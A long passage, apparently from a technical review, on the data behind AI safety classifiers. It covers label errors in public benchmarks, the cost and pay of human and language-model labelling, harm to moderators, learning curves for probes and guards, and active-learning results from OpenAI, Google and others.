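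The procedure saves a great deal of expert time, but the three runs are not independent because they use the same model. If GLM-5.1 misjudges what counts as hate speech, it will probably repeat the mistake in each run, and only the expert can correct it. But the expert never sees an example whose original label contains the same mistake. Cleaning also removed nearly 797,000 examples. An automatic filter probably removed most of them, since experts are unlikely to have read anywhere near that many one by one.

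When Nahum and colleagues removed or reversed the training labels that conflicted with their models' confident predictions, the performance of models trained on the data rose by up to 4%.

### Errors in public benchmarks

Errors in test data make good classifiers look bad. CourtGuard is a system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy. Its verdicts differed from many benchmark labels, so Suleymanov and colleagues had three people review the disputed items. The team changed a label only if all three reviewers agreed with CourtGuard's verdict. It changed 14.67% of the labels for BeaverTails and 14.44% of those for ToxicChat.

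These percentages describe the samples the team tested (22 of 150 items from BeaverTails and 39 of 270 from ToxicChat), not the full datasets. The reviewers looked only at items where CourtGuard disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong labels that CourtGuard agreed with, and the real error rate may be higher. But they also judged CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have influenced them. The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study were a fairer check because they did not see the models' verdicts.

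This kind of review also favours the system that selects the items. Across all eight benchmarks, the new labels removed 92 of the 258 errors that CourtGuard made in its best configuration, compared with 70 of WildGuard's 286 errors and 52 of Llama Guard 4's 437.

Some of the changes correct plain mistakes. BeaverTails had given the label "unsafe" to a factual answer about foxglove that mentioned the garden plant can be toxic. Other changes are doubtful. A user asked where to find chop shops (garages that break up stolen cars), and the model suggested contacting the Los Angeles police and checking with junkyards. HarmBench, another benchmark, had labelled this answer safe, and the team changed the label to unsafe.

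Suleymanov and colleagues do not attribute most of the changes to careless labelling. In ToxicChat, for instance, some items have no response. ToxicChat's labels can mark the user's message as toxic, while CourtGuard's policy applies to the response, and an empty response cannot help anyone do harm. Each label is correct under its own rules, so it would be wrong to say that 14% of ToxicChat's labels are errors.

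According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent failures of its own guard on English benchmarks and judged the benchmark label wrong in 731 (51.5%). It accepted 648 as real errors and left 41 undecided. It judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses (prompts labelled harmful that HaloGuard classified as safe), but in only 3% of the apparent false alarms. After Astroware corrected the labels it judged wrong, the measured share of harmful prompts missed by the smaller of its two models fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

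Astroware benefits from this conclusion, and it judged the prompts by its own written policy, which it had also used to generate HaloGuard's training data. A guard will naturally make fewer errors when it is graded against the policy it was trained on. For example, Astroware says the benchmark mislabels a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you." It also disputes the label on a Spanish prompt about how to stalk somebody's Facebook photos, which it considers safe because looking at public photos is legal. A company with a stricter harassment policy could defend the benchmark's label in both cases.

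The company accepted nearly all the false alarms as its own mistakes, which makes the review more credible. But the reviewers did not check HaloGuard's successes, so *HaloGuard 1.0* is too generous in calling the corrected figures conservative on the grounds that some failures went unreviewed. If the benchmark wrongly labels harmless jokes as harmful, HaloGuard probably flagged some of them and was marked correct. Fixing those labels would add to its false alarms. The larger model's uncorrected figures are also uncertain, since *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its miss rate as 7.7% in one place and 9.6% in another.

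A third developer, FutureAGI, also found that too many texts had been labelled unsafe. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes how the company had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel 48,218 texts, most of them apparently from public datasets. The model changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from unsafe to safe and 341 the other way. Avinash and colleagues checked samples of the changes and report that many of the original labels were based on keywords, without regard to context. But they had first converted the labels of many different datasets into four categories of their own, which may have caused some of the apparent errors.

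Public datasets probably label too many harmless texts as unsafe, since three developers using different methods all found clear examples. However, none of the three reviews gives a trustworthy error rate. To get one, people with no stake in any guard would have to label a random sample without seeing the guard's or the benchmark's label, and the sample would have to include items on which the two agree.

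### The best score a classifier can get

Wrong test labels limit how well even a perfect classifier can score. Suppose a test has 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped at random. A perfect classifier flags the 500 truly unsafe prompts, but 50 of them are mislabelled as safe and count as false alarms. The 50 safe prompts mislabelled as unsafe count as misses. Precision and recall are both 0.90, so F1 is 0.90.

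More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the prompts is unsafe and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped, a perfect classifier scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi(1-e)}{2\pi(1-e)+e}$$

If a fraction $e$ of the test labels are flipped at random, a perfect classifier has a measured F1 of $1-e$ on a balanced test. Its score is far lower when unsafe prompts are rare. If they make up 5% of the test and 10% of the labels are flipped, its F1 is only 0.47, because the flipped labels on safe prompts outnumber the unsafe prompts.

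Published differences between guards are often smaller than the effect of labelling errors. For example, DT-Guard beat a larger Qwen3Guard model by an average of 3.4 F1 points. On the ToxicChat sample, no system that Suleymanov and colleagues tested scored above 0.58 with the original labels, but the best scored 0.78 with the new ones.

The calculation assumes random errors, which no classifier can predict. However, a guard can learn consistent errors. If a dataset's labellers regularly marked harmless jokes as harmful, a guard trained on other examples from the same dataset can learn to do the same, and can then score higher than a perfect classifier. A very high score on a benchmark with many wrong labels may therefore mean that the guard has learned the labellers' mistakes.

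## What does labelling cost?

When unsafe texts are rare, most of a labelling budget goes to paying people to read safe ones, so the price of a single judgement is a poor guide to the cost of a training set. The total cost also includes work before and after the labelling, such as writing the policy and auditing the results.

### The parts of the bill

The table shows the cost of a hypothetical project that labels 10,000 prompts, a tenth of them unsafe. All the prices are assumed: one judgement costs $0.20, a specialist earns $75 an hour, and each specialist decision on a disputed or audited prompt costs $1.50.

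| Part | Work | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | 120 hours of a specialist's time | $9,000 |
| Finding candidates | A language model reads 250,000 messages at $0.001 each | $250 |
| Judgements | Three people read each of 10,000 prompts | $6,000 |
| Resolving disagreements | A specialist decides 1,500 prompts | $2,250 |
| Auditing | A specialist checks 500 prompts | $750 |
| Relabelling after a policy change | Three people reread 2,000 prompts | $1,200 |
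| Total | | $19,450 |

The judgements make up less than a third of the total cost. Writing the policy is the largest expense here, but a team does it only once, so its share would shrink in a larger project.

Time spent on wording the questions for labellers can reduce later costs, because higher agreement leaves fewer disputes to settle. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowd workers label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. In a pilot with a single question, agreement was only 0.175 on Fleiss' kappa. They then asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

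Reviewers raise the cost of labelling because they earn more than annotators. *Human + AI* (Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the labelling company Centific, describes teams with one reviewer for every two or three annotators. Often two people do the same task, and if their answers differ too much, a third person decides.

### The cost of one confirmed unsafe example

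If several people judge every item in a pool, the judgements needed to find one unsafe example cost:

$$\text{cost per unsafe example} = \frac{\text{price per judgement} \times \text{judges per item}}{\text{base rate}}$$

If three judges label each text at the assumed $0.20 per label, finding one unsafe example costs $1,500 at a base rate of 0.04%, roughly the rate of self-harm content in OpenAI's 2022 traffic. At a base rate of 10%, it costs $6. The $1,500 also buys about 2,500 labelled safe texts, but that many ordinary texts are of little use for training a classifier.

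Having three people read every obviously safe text is wasteful. If one person reads everything, catching 90% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagging 1% of the safe ones, and two others read only the flagged texts, the cost at the lower base rate falls to about $567. If a language model with the same error rates does the first reading for $0.001 a text, and three people judge what it flags, the cost is about $20. But people then never see the unsafe texts the model misses. Active learning also raises the share of unsafe texts among those people read.

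Hakimi and colleagues' project shows how much a filter can save by removing irrelevant comments before labelling. For $6.14, a Llama model selected the 25,974 comments about immigration from a collection of 277,902. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the selected comments as hostile, or about 2% of the original collection. At the project's price of 8.3 cents per human-labelled comment, the filter cut the cost of finding a hostile comment from about $4.08 to $0.38. The team also had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the discarded comments, and it labelled none as hostile. However, a sample of 500 cannot rule out a rate of 0.6%, or about 1,500 missed hostile comments.

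Developers can also pay people to write unsafe examples. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, physicians received 20 taka for writing an answer and 5 taka for rating one. At the same ratio, an unsafe prompt would cost $0.80 to write and $0.60 for three people to check. The total of $1.40 is about a thousandth of $1,500, which helps to explain why developers commission examples for rare categories even though these may differ from real prompts.

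### What people earn and how long they take

Developers of safety classifiers often say little about what they pay annotators. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), for example, reports that a stable team of 20 to 30 annotators earned well above regional market rates, but gives no amount.

Research projects tend to be more open about pay. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) reports the pay for labelling tweets, and *SafeTutors* (2026) reports the pay for judging answers and conversations from AI tutors. For *MetaHarm* (2025), Jo and Wojcieszak paid Mechanical Turk workers to label YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The last column of the table is calculated from the published pay and times, excluding platform fees.

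| Task | Hourly pay | Time per judgement | Pay per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok comment, crowd worker (Hakimi and colleagues) | £9, about $12 | 11 seconds | $0.04 |
| Medical answer, physician (*BanTMedQA*) | 300 taka, about $2.50 | 1 minute | $0.04 |
| YouTube video, crowd worker (Jo and Wojcieszak) | $6.53 | 44 seconds | $0.08 |
| Tweet, crowd worker (*CrowdWorkSheets*) | $25 or more | At most 23 seconds | $0.16 |
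| Tutor's answer, undergraduate (*SafeTutors*) | $5 | 2.5 minutes | $0.21 |
| Tutoring conversation, undergraduate (*SafeTutors*) | $5 | 6 minutes | $0.50 |

The assumed $0.20 is therefore high for a short comment but low for a conversation. Expertise also raises the price. The doctoral students in *SafeTutors* earned $15 an hour, so an answer would cost about $0.63 if they took as long as the undergraduates. The physicians' work was cheap because pay in Bangladesh is low. They averaged 4–30% more per hour than a newly hired government doctor for writing and rating combined, but somewhat less for rating alone. ExpGuard, a guard for specialist subjects, was built with an automated pipeline instead.

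Some projects hire part-time staff rather than paying by the item. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes eight people who worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour. Their wages came to at least $20,400 before bonuses.

The best-known figures for safety labelling come from Kenya. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that people labelling toxic text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour and were asked to label up to 250 passages per nine-hour shift. Their employer, Sama, said that they could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and were asked to label 70 passages per shift (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid workers in Kenia to filter toxic content*). Depending on whose figures are right, workers earned between 5 and 48 cents per passage. OpenAI would have paid more per passage,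 since Sama had its own costs.

### Labels from language models

Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label all 25,974 of their filtered comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. They compared classifiers trained on 24,774 of these labels with classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which they valued at $316. The larger set gave better results with three of the four encoders. With ModernGBERT, one of the three, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments rose from 0.726 to 0.771. With the fourth encoder, this average fell from 0.740 to 0.718.

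The saving is somewhat smaller than the team's "one-tenth the cost" suggests. The $316 figure is the training comments' share of the total bill, based on the number of comments, but only one person read each training comment, while three or six read each test comment. Dividing the bill by the number of judgements instead puts the training labels at about $194, or seven times the cost of GPT-5.2's. The comparison also covers only one task in one language.

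Language models make policy changes cheaper too. If a rule changes, a developer can edit the instructions and relabel the whole pool for another $28, although someone still has to check the new labels.

Crowd labels can cost more than a model's labels and be less accurate. Jo and Wojcieszak spent about $6,000 on crowd labels for 20,000 videos, with three workers per video, and about $3,500 on three runs of GPT-4-Turbo. Measured against labels from trained students, the crowd's AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4-Turbo's was 0.70. The workers also agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.21. They spent 44 seconds per video, so many probably watched very little.

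Well-trained reviewers can still be worth their price. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six language models on 1,500 social media videos. The reviewers cost $974 and had an F1 of 0.98, while the models cost $25 to $459 and had F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.91. The comparison is biased towards the reviewers, because a senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their decisions. The authors work for Zefr, a company that screens videos for advertisers. The models they tested are now old.

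### Using AI to help people write examples

Rajgarhia and colleagues tested whether AI tools could help people write training data faster in 13 locales, each a language as used in one country, such as Dutch in Belgium. The writers composed prompts containing invented personal details, to train guardrails that detect such details. The tools suggested realistic fake passport numbers and addresses, used GPT-4o to check whether a prompt followed its instructions, and warned writers when their latest prompts were too similar.

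In each locale, one group completed 100 tasks by hand and another completed 100 with the tools. The groups had the same numbers of annotators and reviewers and the same mix of instructions. Average handling time, including review, was about 43% lower with the tools. The reduction ranged from 15% to 70% across locales.

A large saving is plausible, since looking up the format of a Norwegian identity number is slow work that software can do instantly. But different people worked in the two groups, so some of the difference may reflect their skill. Centific also sells this kind of service. Its team did not measure the tools separately or train a classifier on the prompts. The result is weak evidence about the cost of judging hate speech, which doesn't involve looking up formats like these. Even if judgements became 43% cheaper, each unsafe example would still cost $855 at a base rate of 0.04%.

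### The harm to people who read the material

The Kenyan project ended eight months early, in February 2022, because of the distress it caused. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful.

Larger studies have looked at content moderators, who do similar work but also see images and video. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

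Trained interviewers also assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with nobody in the other group, and 58% of the moderators had suffered major depression in the past, compared with 27% of the other group. The moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms, but only one met the criteria for a diagnosis. Questionnaires alone may therefore exaggerate the rate of PTSD.

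The study cannot show that the work caused these problems, since people with a history of depression may be more likely to take or keep such jobs. Longer daily exposure did not reliably predict worse health, perhaps because most moderators were exposed only briefly each day. Even so, the rates of these problems are high enough that an employer should plan for harm. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellbeing were more depressed.

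Ghosh and colleagues report that Nvidia used only volunteers for Aegis 2.0 and had them sign an acknowledgement that they would see adult content. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, supportive teams and training in coping skills, but give no costs for these measures. For a labeller who earns $600 for a 40-hour week, a weekly hour of counselling at an assumed $100, plus $15 for the labeller's time, adds about 19%. That would add $1,150 to the $6,000 cost of the imaginary project above. Limiting work on harmful material to four hours a day costs little if the employer has other useful work for the remaining hours. Otherwise, it doubles the price of every judgement.

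Language models can reduce how much people have to read, but may leave them with the hardest material. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that human workers increasingly handle the more complex and sensitive content as companies automate routine labelling.

### When cheap labels are a false economy

Training costs very little compared with labelling. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) timed DistilBERT, a small text encoder, on an older GPU. At the measured speed, ten passes through 25,000 short examples would take under two minutes and cost about nine cents, assuming $3 per GPU hour. Fine-tuning a guard model with eight billion parameters on a set the size of Aegis 2.0 (34,248 items) should take about two hours on a modern GPU and cost roughly $5. Labelling a set that size, with three judgements per item at $0.20 each, would cost about $20,500.

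Running the classifier can cost far more than training it. The table shows the estimated cost of checking a million messages a day. The first row uses Luccioli and colleagues' timings, the second assumes 500 tokens per message, and the third uses Hakimi and colleagues' price for short comments.

| Classifier | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | $0.07 | $27 |
| Guard with eight billion parameters | $17 | $6,100 |
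| GPT-5.2, at batch prices | $1,078 | $393,000 |

The costs in the first two rows apply only if the GPU is always busy or doing other work. Reserving a GPU all day for the classifier would cost $72. Replacing GPT-5.2 with a small classifier would still save about $1,000 a day, enough to pay for the hypothetical labelling project in three weeks. At 1,000 messages a day, GPT-5.2 would cost about $393 a year, so labelling a training set to replace it would make little financial sense. The developer would still need some labelled examples to test GPT-5.2.

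In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) found that running a large model on every image ad was impractical, and that collecting enough human labels to train a small one was expensive. They selected fewer than 0.1% of 400 million images for the large model to review, then copied its labels to near-identical images.

Poor labels also cost money after training. If people review every flag at $0.20, a 1% false-positive rate on a million messages a day costs about $2,000 a day. Another $10,000 spent on labelled hard negatives would pay for itself in ten days if it halved that rate. If the system blocks flagged messages automatically, the developer saves the review cost, but the system refuses users' harmless requests.

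Labels from language models can also make human review less effective. In Hakimi and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for classifiers trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels. A company that sends only uncertain cases to people would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by the GPT-5.2-trained classifiers. It would need to use some of the money it saved on labels to check confident decisions too.

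## How many examples are needed, and which ones?

A few hundred examples can be enough to train a useful safety classifier, but in other projects classifiers have kept improving after 6,000 carefully labelled ones. Much of the difference comes from the pretrained model, and the rest from how many kinds of content the policy covers and which texts people label.

### How performance grows with the number of labels

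A learning curve shows how a classifier's performance changes as its training set grows. It usually rises steeply and then flattens. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured these curves for probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. They had to build their own datasets because, on many public safety sets, a probe either came close to its best score after 32 labels or was still improving when the examples ran out.

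The new datasets consist of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request is for a printer that can make passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one is for a printer that can make stage money at home. This makes classification harder than on many public datasets, where individual words are enough to predict the label.

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. They found that the error falls towards a floor that depends on the size of the model:

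$$E(N,D) = F(N) + \bigl(0.5 - F(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad F(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $D$ is the number of labels and $F(N)$ is the floor. The probe has covered half the distance from guessing to the floor when $D\sqrt{N}$ equals $B$. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the task of telling true statements from false ones, $A$ is 0.15, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and $B$ is 3,400. With these values, the formula gives the following AUCs:

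| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A probe on the largest model does about as well with 1,000 labels as a probe on the smallest model does with 100,000. This is probably because the larger model already represents the distinction clearly, so the probe only has to find it.

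The formula is a rough fit. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the halfway point came at 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, compared with about 4,800 and 400 under the shared formula. The constants also change with the task and the model family. For the newer Qwen3.5 models, $B$ is only 400. A team therefore can't use this table to set its own labelling budget, but it can fit the formula to small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Wu and Wei's predictions for the next larger model were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

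The best type of probe also depends on the number of labels. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a simple probe that reads one layer at the last token did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, while a probe that reads every layer at every token did better with more. The second probe has many more weights to learn (almost thirty times as many on the 7-billion-parameter model), so it needs more examples to train well.

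Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had already seen a similar plateau when they trained the linear probe for their weapons classifiers, and they used only about a quarter of their data because more examples brought no improvement. They don't give the size of the full dataset, so we can't tell how many labels they used. They also trained the probe on labels from another classifier, and copying a good classifier's continuous scores may take fewer examples than learning from people's yes-or-no judgements. However, they found that ordinary labels from their synthetic data worked about as well.

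### Learning curves for guards that write their verdicts

The learning curve of a guard model can also flatten early, even though the model has billions of parameters. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The training examples came from WildGuardMix, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the correct label. For each training-set size, the team drew four random subsets and trained a separate guard on each.

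| Training examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

Training on the whole set of nearly 87,000 examples gave 0.841, so the last 80,000 or so added almost nothing on these tests. With 500 examples, scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 across random subsets, so two teams drawing from the same pool could easily end up with guards whose scores differed by 0.02. Most of this variation disappeared with 1,000 examples, although four subsets are too few to measure it precisely.

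The low score at 500 examples is partly due to short training. The team trained every guard in the table for the same number of passes through its data, so the guards with fewer examples also received fewer updates. When it trained a guard on a single set of 500 examples for 50 passes, F1 rose to 0.828, the same as with 2,500 examples. A developer with a small set should try training for longer before paying for more labels.

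Llama 3.1 8B was also a good classifier before any of this training. It scored 0.774, better than the average guard trained briefly on 500 examples, and the best guard in the table improved on it by less than 0.07. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the small data requirement to reasoning, but the only ordinary guard they compare theirs with was trained on the full set (it scored 0.832). An ordinary guard may have needed just as few examples.

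*PSRT* (2025), which presents a way to make reasoning guards faster, found similarly little benefit from more data. Its method did about as well with 2,500 or 5,000 examples as with 40,000. But the method started from the GuardReasoner models, which were already guards, so the examples only had to teach them a new way of working.

Wu and colleagues compared two safety classifiers built from the same model, Qwen3-8B. YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.80 million examples, did better than Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million, at judging both the reasoning and the final answers of other models. The two training sets also differ in their sources and labels, so the extra 1.6 million examples may not be the cause.

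### Active learning, step by step

Active learning spends the labelling budget on texts from which the current classifier is likely to learn more than from a random sample:

1. Train a first classifier on whatever labelled examples are available.
2. Score a large random sample of unlabelled traffic with it.
3. Use the scores to choose a small batch of texts.
4. Have people label the batch.
5. Add the batch to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2 until the classifier stops improving on a separate set of labelled traffic.

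Markov and colleagues used three methods side by side for the third step. The first, uncertainty sampling, picks texts with scores closest to 0.5. A training update is proportional to the difference between the label and the classifier's probability $p$. If that probability is right, the text is unsafe with probability $p$ and safe with probability $1-p$, so the expected size of the difference is:

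$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the expected gap between score and label is 0.5 for a text scored 0.5 and about 0.04 for one scored 0.02. A label on the uncertain text should therefore correct the classifier about 13 times as much, on average.

The second method picks at random from texts that score above a threshold in some category. A new classifier's probabilities are often wrong, especially in a category for which it has seen few examples, so the expected correction for a text that scores 0.95, only 0.095 by the same calculation, may be too low. Reading the high-scoring texts finds more unsafe texts in rare categories. It also finds harmless texts that the classifier confidently rates as unsafe, such as the ones with a "#" sign that OpenAI's early models rated as hateful.

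The third method is random sampling, which keeps part of the training data representative of the traffic. It is also the only one of the three that can find unsafe texts that the classifier scores near zero, though it finds very few. Suppose a pool of 500,000 texts contains 200 about self-harm, and the classifier scores 80 of these near zero. A random draw of 700 texts has only about one chance in ten of including any of the 80. Active learning can therefore miss such texts for many rounds, and a developer still needs red teams and user reports to find them.

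The OpenAI team then pooled the chosen texts and sampled from them, weighting each group by the square root of its size so that large groups did not dominate. A group with 10,000 texts would get ten times the weight of a group with 100, instead of a hundred times.

### What OpenAI gained from it

Markov and colleagues compared this mixture of methods with purely random sampling. Both versions started from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts, then the team labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained the model.

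About 40% of the actively chosen texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The gain was largest in some of the rarest categories:

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |

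At these rates, 6,000 randomly chosen texts would include about five on self-harm, while 6,000 actively chosen ones would include about 111. The labelling cost per self-harm example would therefore fall by a factor of roughly 20.

The actively trained classifier was also better in every category on about 5,500 separate production texts, and in some rare categories its score was up to ten times as high. This is good evidence because both versions used the same starting data, number of new labels and test. The team tested uncertainty sampling and the selection of high-scoring texts only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

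Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, reached a similar conclusion about abusive language. They simulated active learning on two labelled datasets, varying the share of abusive texts. Active learning needed a fraction of the labels to match a classifier trained on the full dataset, and it was most useful when abuse was rare.

The large share of unsafe texts in the training set inflates the classifier's scores, because the classifier learns that base rate. If 40% of the training texts are unsafe but only 3.4% of the traffic is, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 5%. This calculation assumes that the two sets differ only in their base rates, but texts chosen by active learning are also harder than usual. It is safest to choose the threshold on a random sample of traffic, not on the texts that active learning selected.

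### Google's 450 examples against 100,000

The most striking claim for small training sets comes from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a form of active learning that looks for pairs of similar ads on opposite sides of the line between safe and unsafe:

1. A language model receives a description of the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a large collection of ads. It misses many of the bad ones because nobody has trained it for the task yet.
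2. Software groups the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for those labelled "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds the ads that are closest together but have different labels. If there are more pairs than the experts have time for, it favours those that cover more of the collection.
4. Experts label the ads in these pairs.
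5. The team randomly splits the expert labels into two sets, one for testing the model and one for fine-tuning it.
6. The improved model labels the collection again. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves.

Uncertainty sampling alone can select hundreds of nearly identical borderline texts. The clusters help avoid this by spreading the experts' work over different kinds of ads.

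Krause and Chang tried the method on an easier and a harder task, using two small Gemini Nano models with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. The expert training sets had about 400 ads for the easier task, after six rounds, and 250 for the harder one, after five. The results are Cohen's kappas between each model and the experts:

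| Task | Model | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model performed much better when trained on a few hundred expert labels than on 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did equally badly with both. It may not have represented the ads well enough for either kind of training to help, which would fit Wu and Wei's finding that larger models need fewer labels. Even the larger model's agreement with the experts was well below the experts' agreement with each other.

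The saving is still large. At the prices assumed for the hypothetical project in the previous section, 100,000 crowd judgements would cost $20,000, while having two experts label about 650 ads, enough to train and test on the easier task, would cost about $1,950. The number of training examples in this experiment fell roughly 220- to 400-fold, depending on the task and on whether the easier task had 400 or 450 examples (Krause and Chang give both figures). The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which Google gives no results.

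It is tempting to conclude that expert labels are worth hundreds of times as much as crowd labels. The experiment can't show that, because several things changed at once:

- **Labels:** The crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one.
- **Selection:** The experts labelled ads that the software had chosen because they were easy to confuse.
- **Class balance:** About 40% of the expert examples were positive (they contained the unwanted content), compared with about 5% of the crowd examples.

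The crowd sets each had about 5,000 positive examples, compared with about 160 in the larger expert set. But a model fine-tuned on data that is 95% benign can learn to answer "benign" nearly every time, which gives a low kappa. Rebalancing the crowd data alone might have closed part of the gap. To separate the three effects, Google would need to have experts label a random sample and crowd workers label the boundary pairs, then train on both sets with the same share of positive examples.

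The test also favoured the expert-trained models, because its ads came from the same selection process as their training examples. A model trained on the crowd labels might do better on ordinary ads. Krause and Chang do not report a false-positive rate on ordinary ads, of which fewer than 1% are clickbait. The tests were also small. With 150 ads on the harder task, the margin of error on a kappa is about 0.15, as large as the improvement.

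Krause and Chang say that experts must agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd data reliably. This rule of thumb comes from Google's own projects, and the experts on the harder task fell just short of it. Advertising is also an unusual subject, because a clickbait classifier has to recognise one kind of content in short commercial texts, whereas a chatbot guard may have to recognise a dozen kinds in long conversations.

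### When 6,487 good labels were not enough

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) supports the opposite conclusion. The team corrected Llama Guard's labels by hand on more than 7,000 Polish texts, most of them answers from language models. Annotators agreed closely on the first 100 texts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92), and after that one person checked each text. The team kept 900 texts for testing and trained on the other 6,487. It then added 8,029 translated examples from WildGuardMix, and finally 135,497 Polish examples from PolyGuard's training data.

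The table shows the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts. HerBERT is a small Polish text encoder, and Llama-PLLuM is a Llama model adapted to Polish.

| Classifier | Test | 6,487 examples | 14,516 examples | 150,013 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | PL-Guard | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.935 |
| Llama Guard 3 | PL-Guard | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.938 |
| Llama-PLLuM | PL-Guard | 0.815 | 0.891 | 0.929 |
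| HerBERT | WildGuard, translated | 0.678 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard, translated | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.836 |
| Llama-PLLuM | WildGuard, translated | 0.395 | 0.478 | 0.698 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that a small batch of high-quality data was "not sufficient for any of the three tested models". That is clearly true of the two Llama models, but HerBERT gained only 0.008 from more training data on the team's own test, a difference that chance could easily produce with 900 texts. On the same texts with typos and other noise added, HerBERT's score fell from 0.913 to 0.879 as the training set grew.

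The extra data greatly improved HerBERT's performance on the translated WildGuard test. It came largely from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the test, so it contained the kinds of prompts and answers that the manual set lacked. The added labels were no better than the original ones, and those in the largest addition came from a pipeline of GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3. The 6,487 manual examples were therefore nearly enough for HerBERT to handle similar texts, but far too few for a different collection.

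### Covering every kind of example

An experiment with probes helps explain why some projects need far more examples than others. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to recognise three concepts: high-stakes conversations, replies that could injure a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training sets, which had between 10 and 590 examples. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation.

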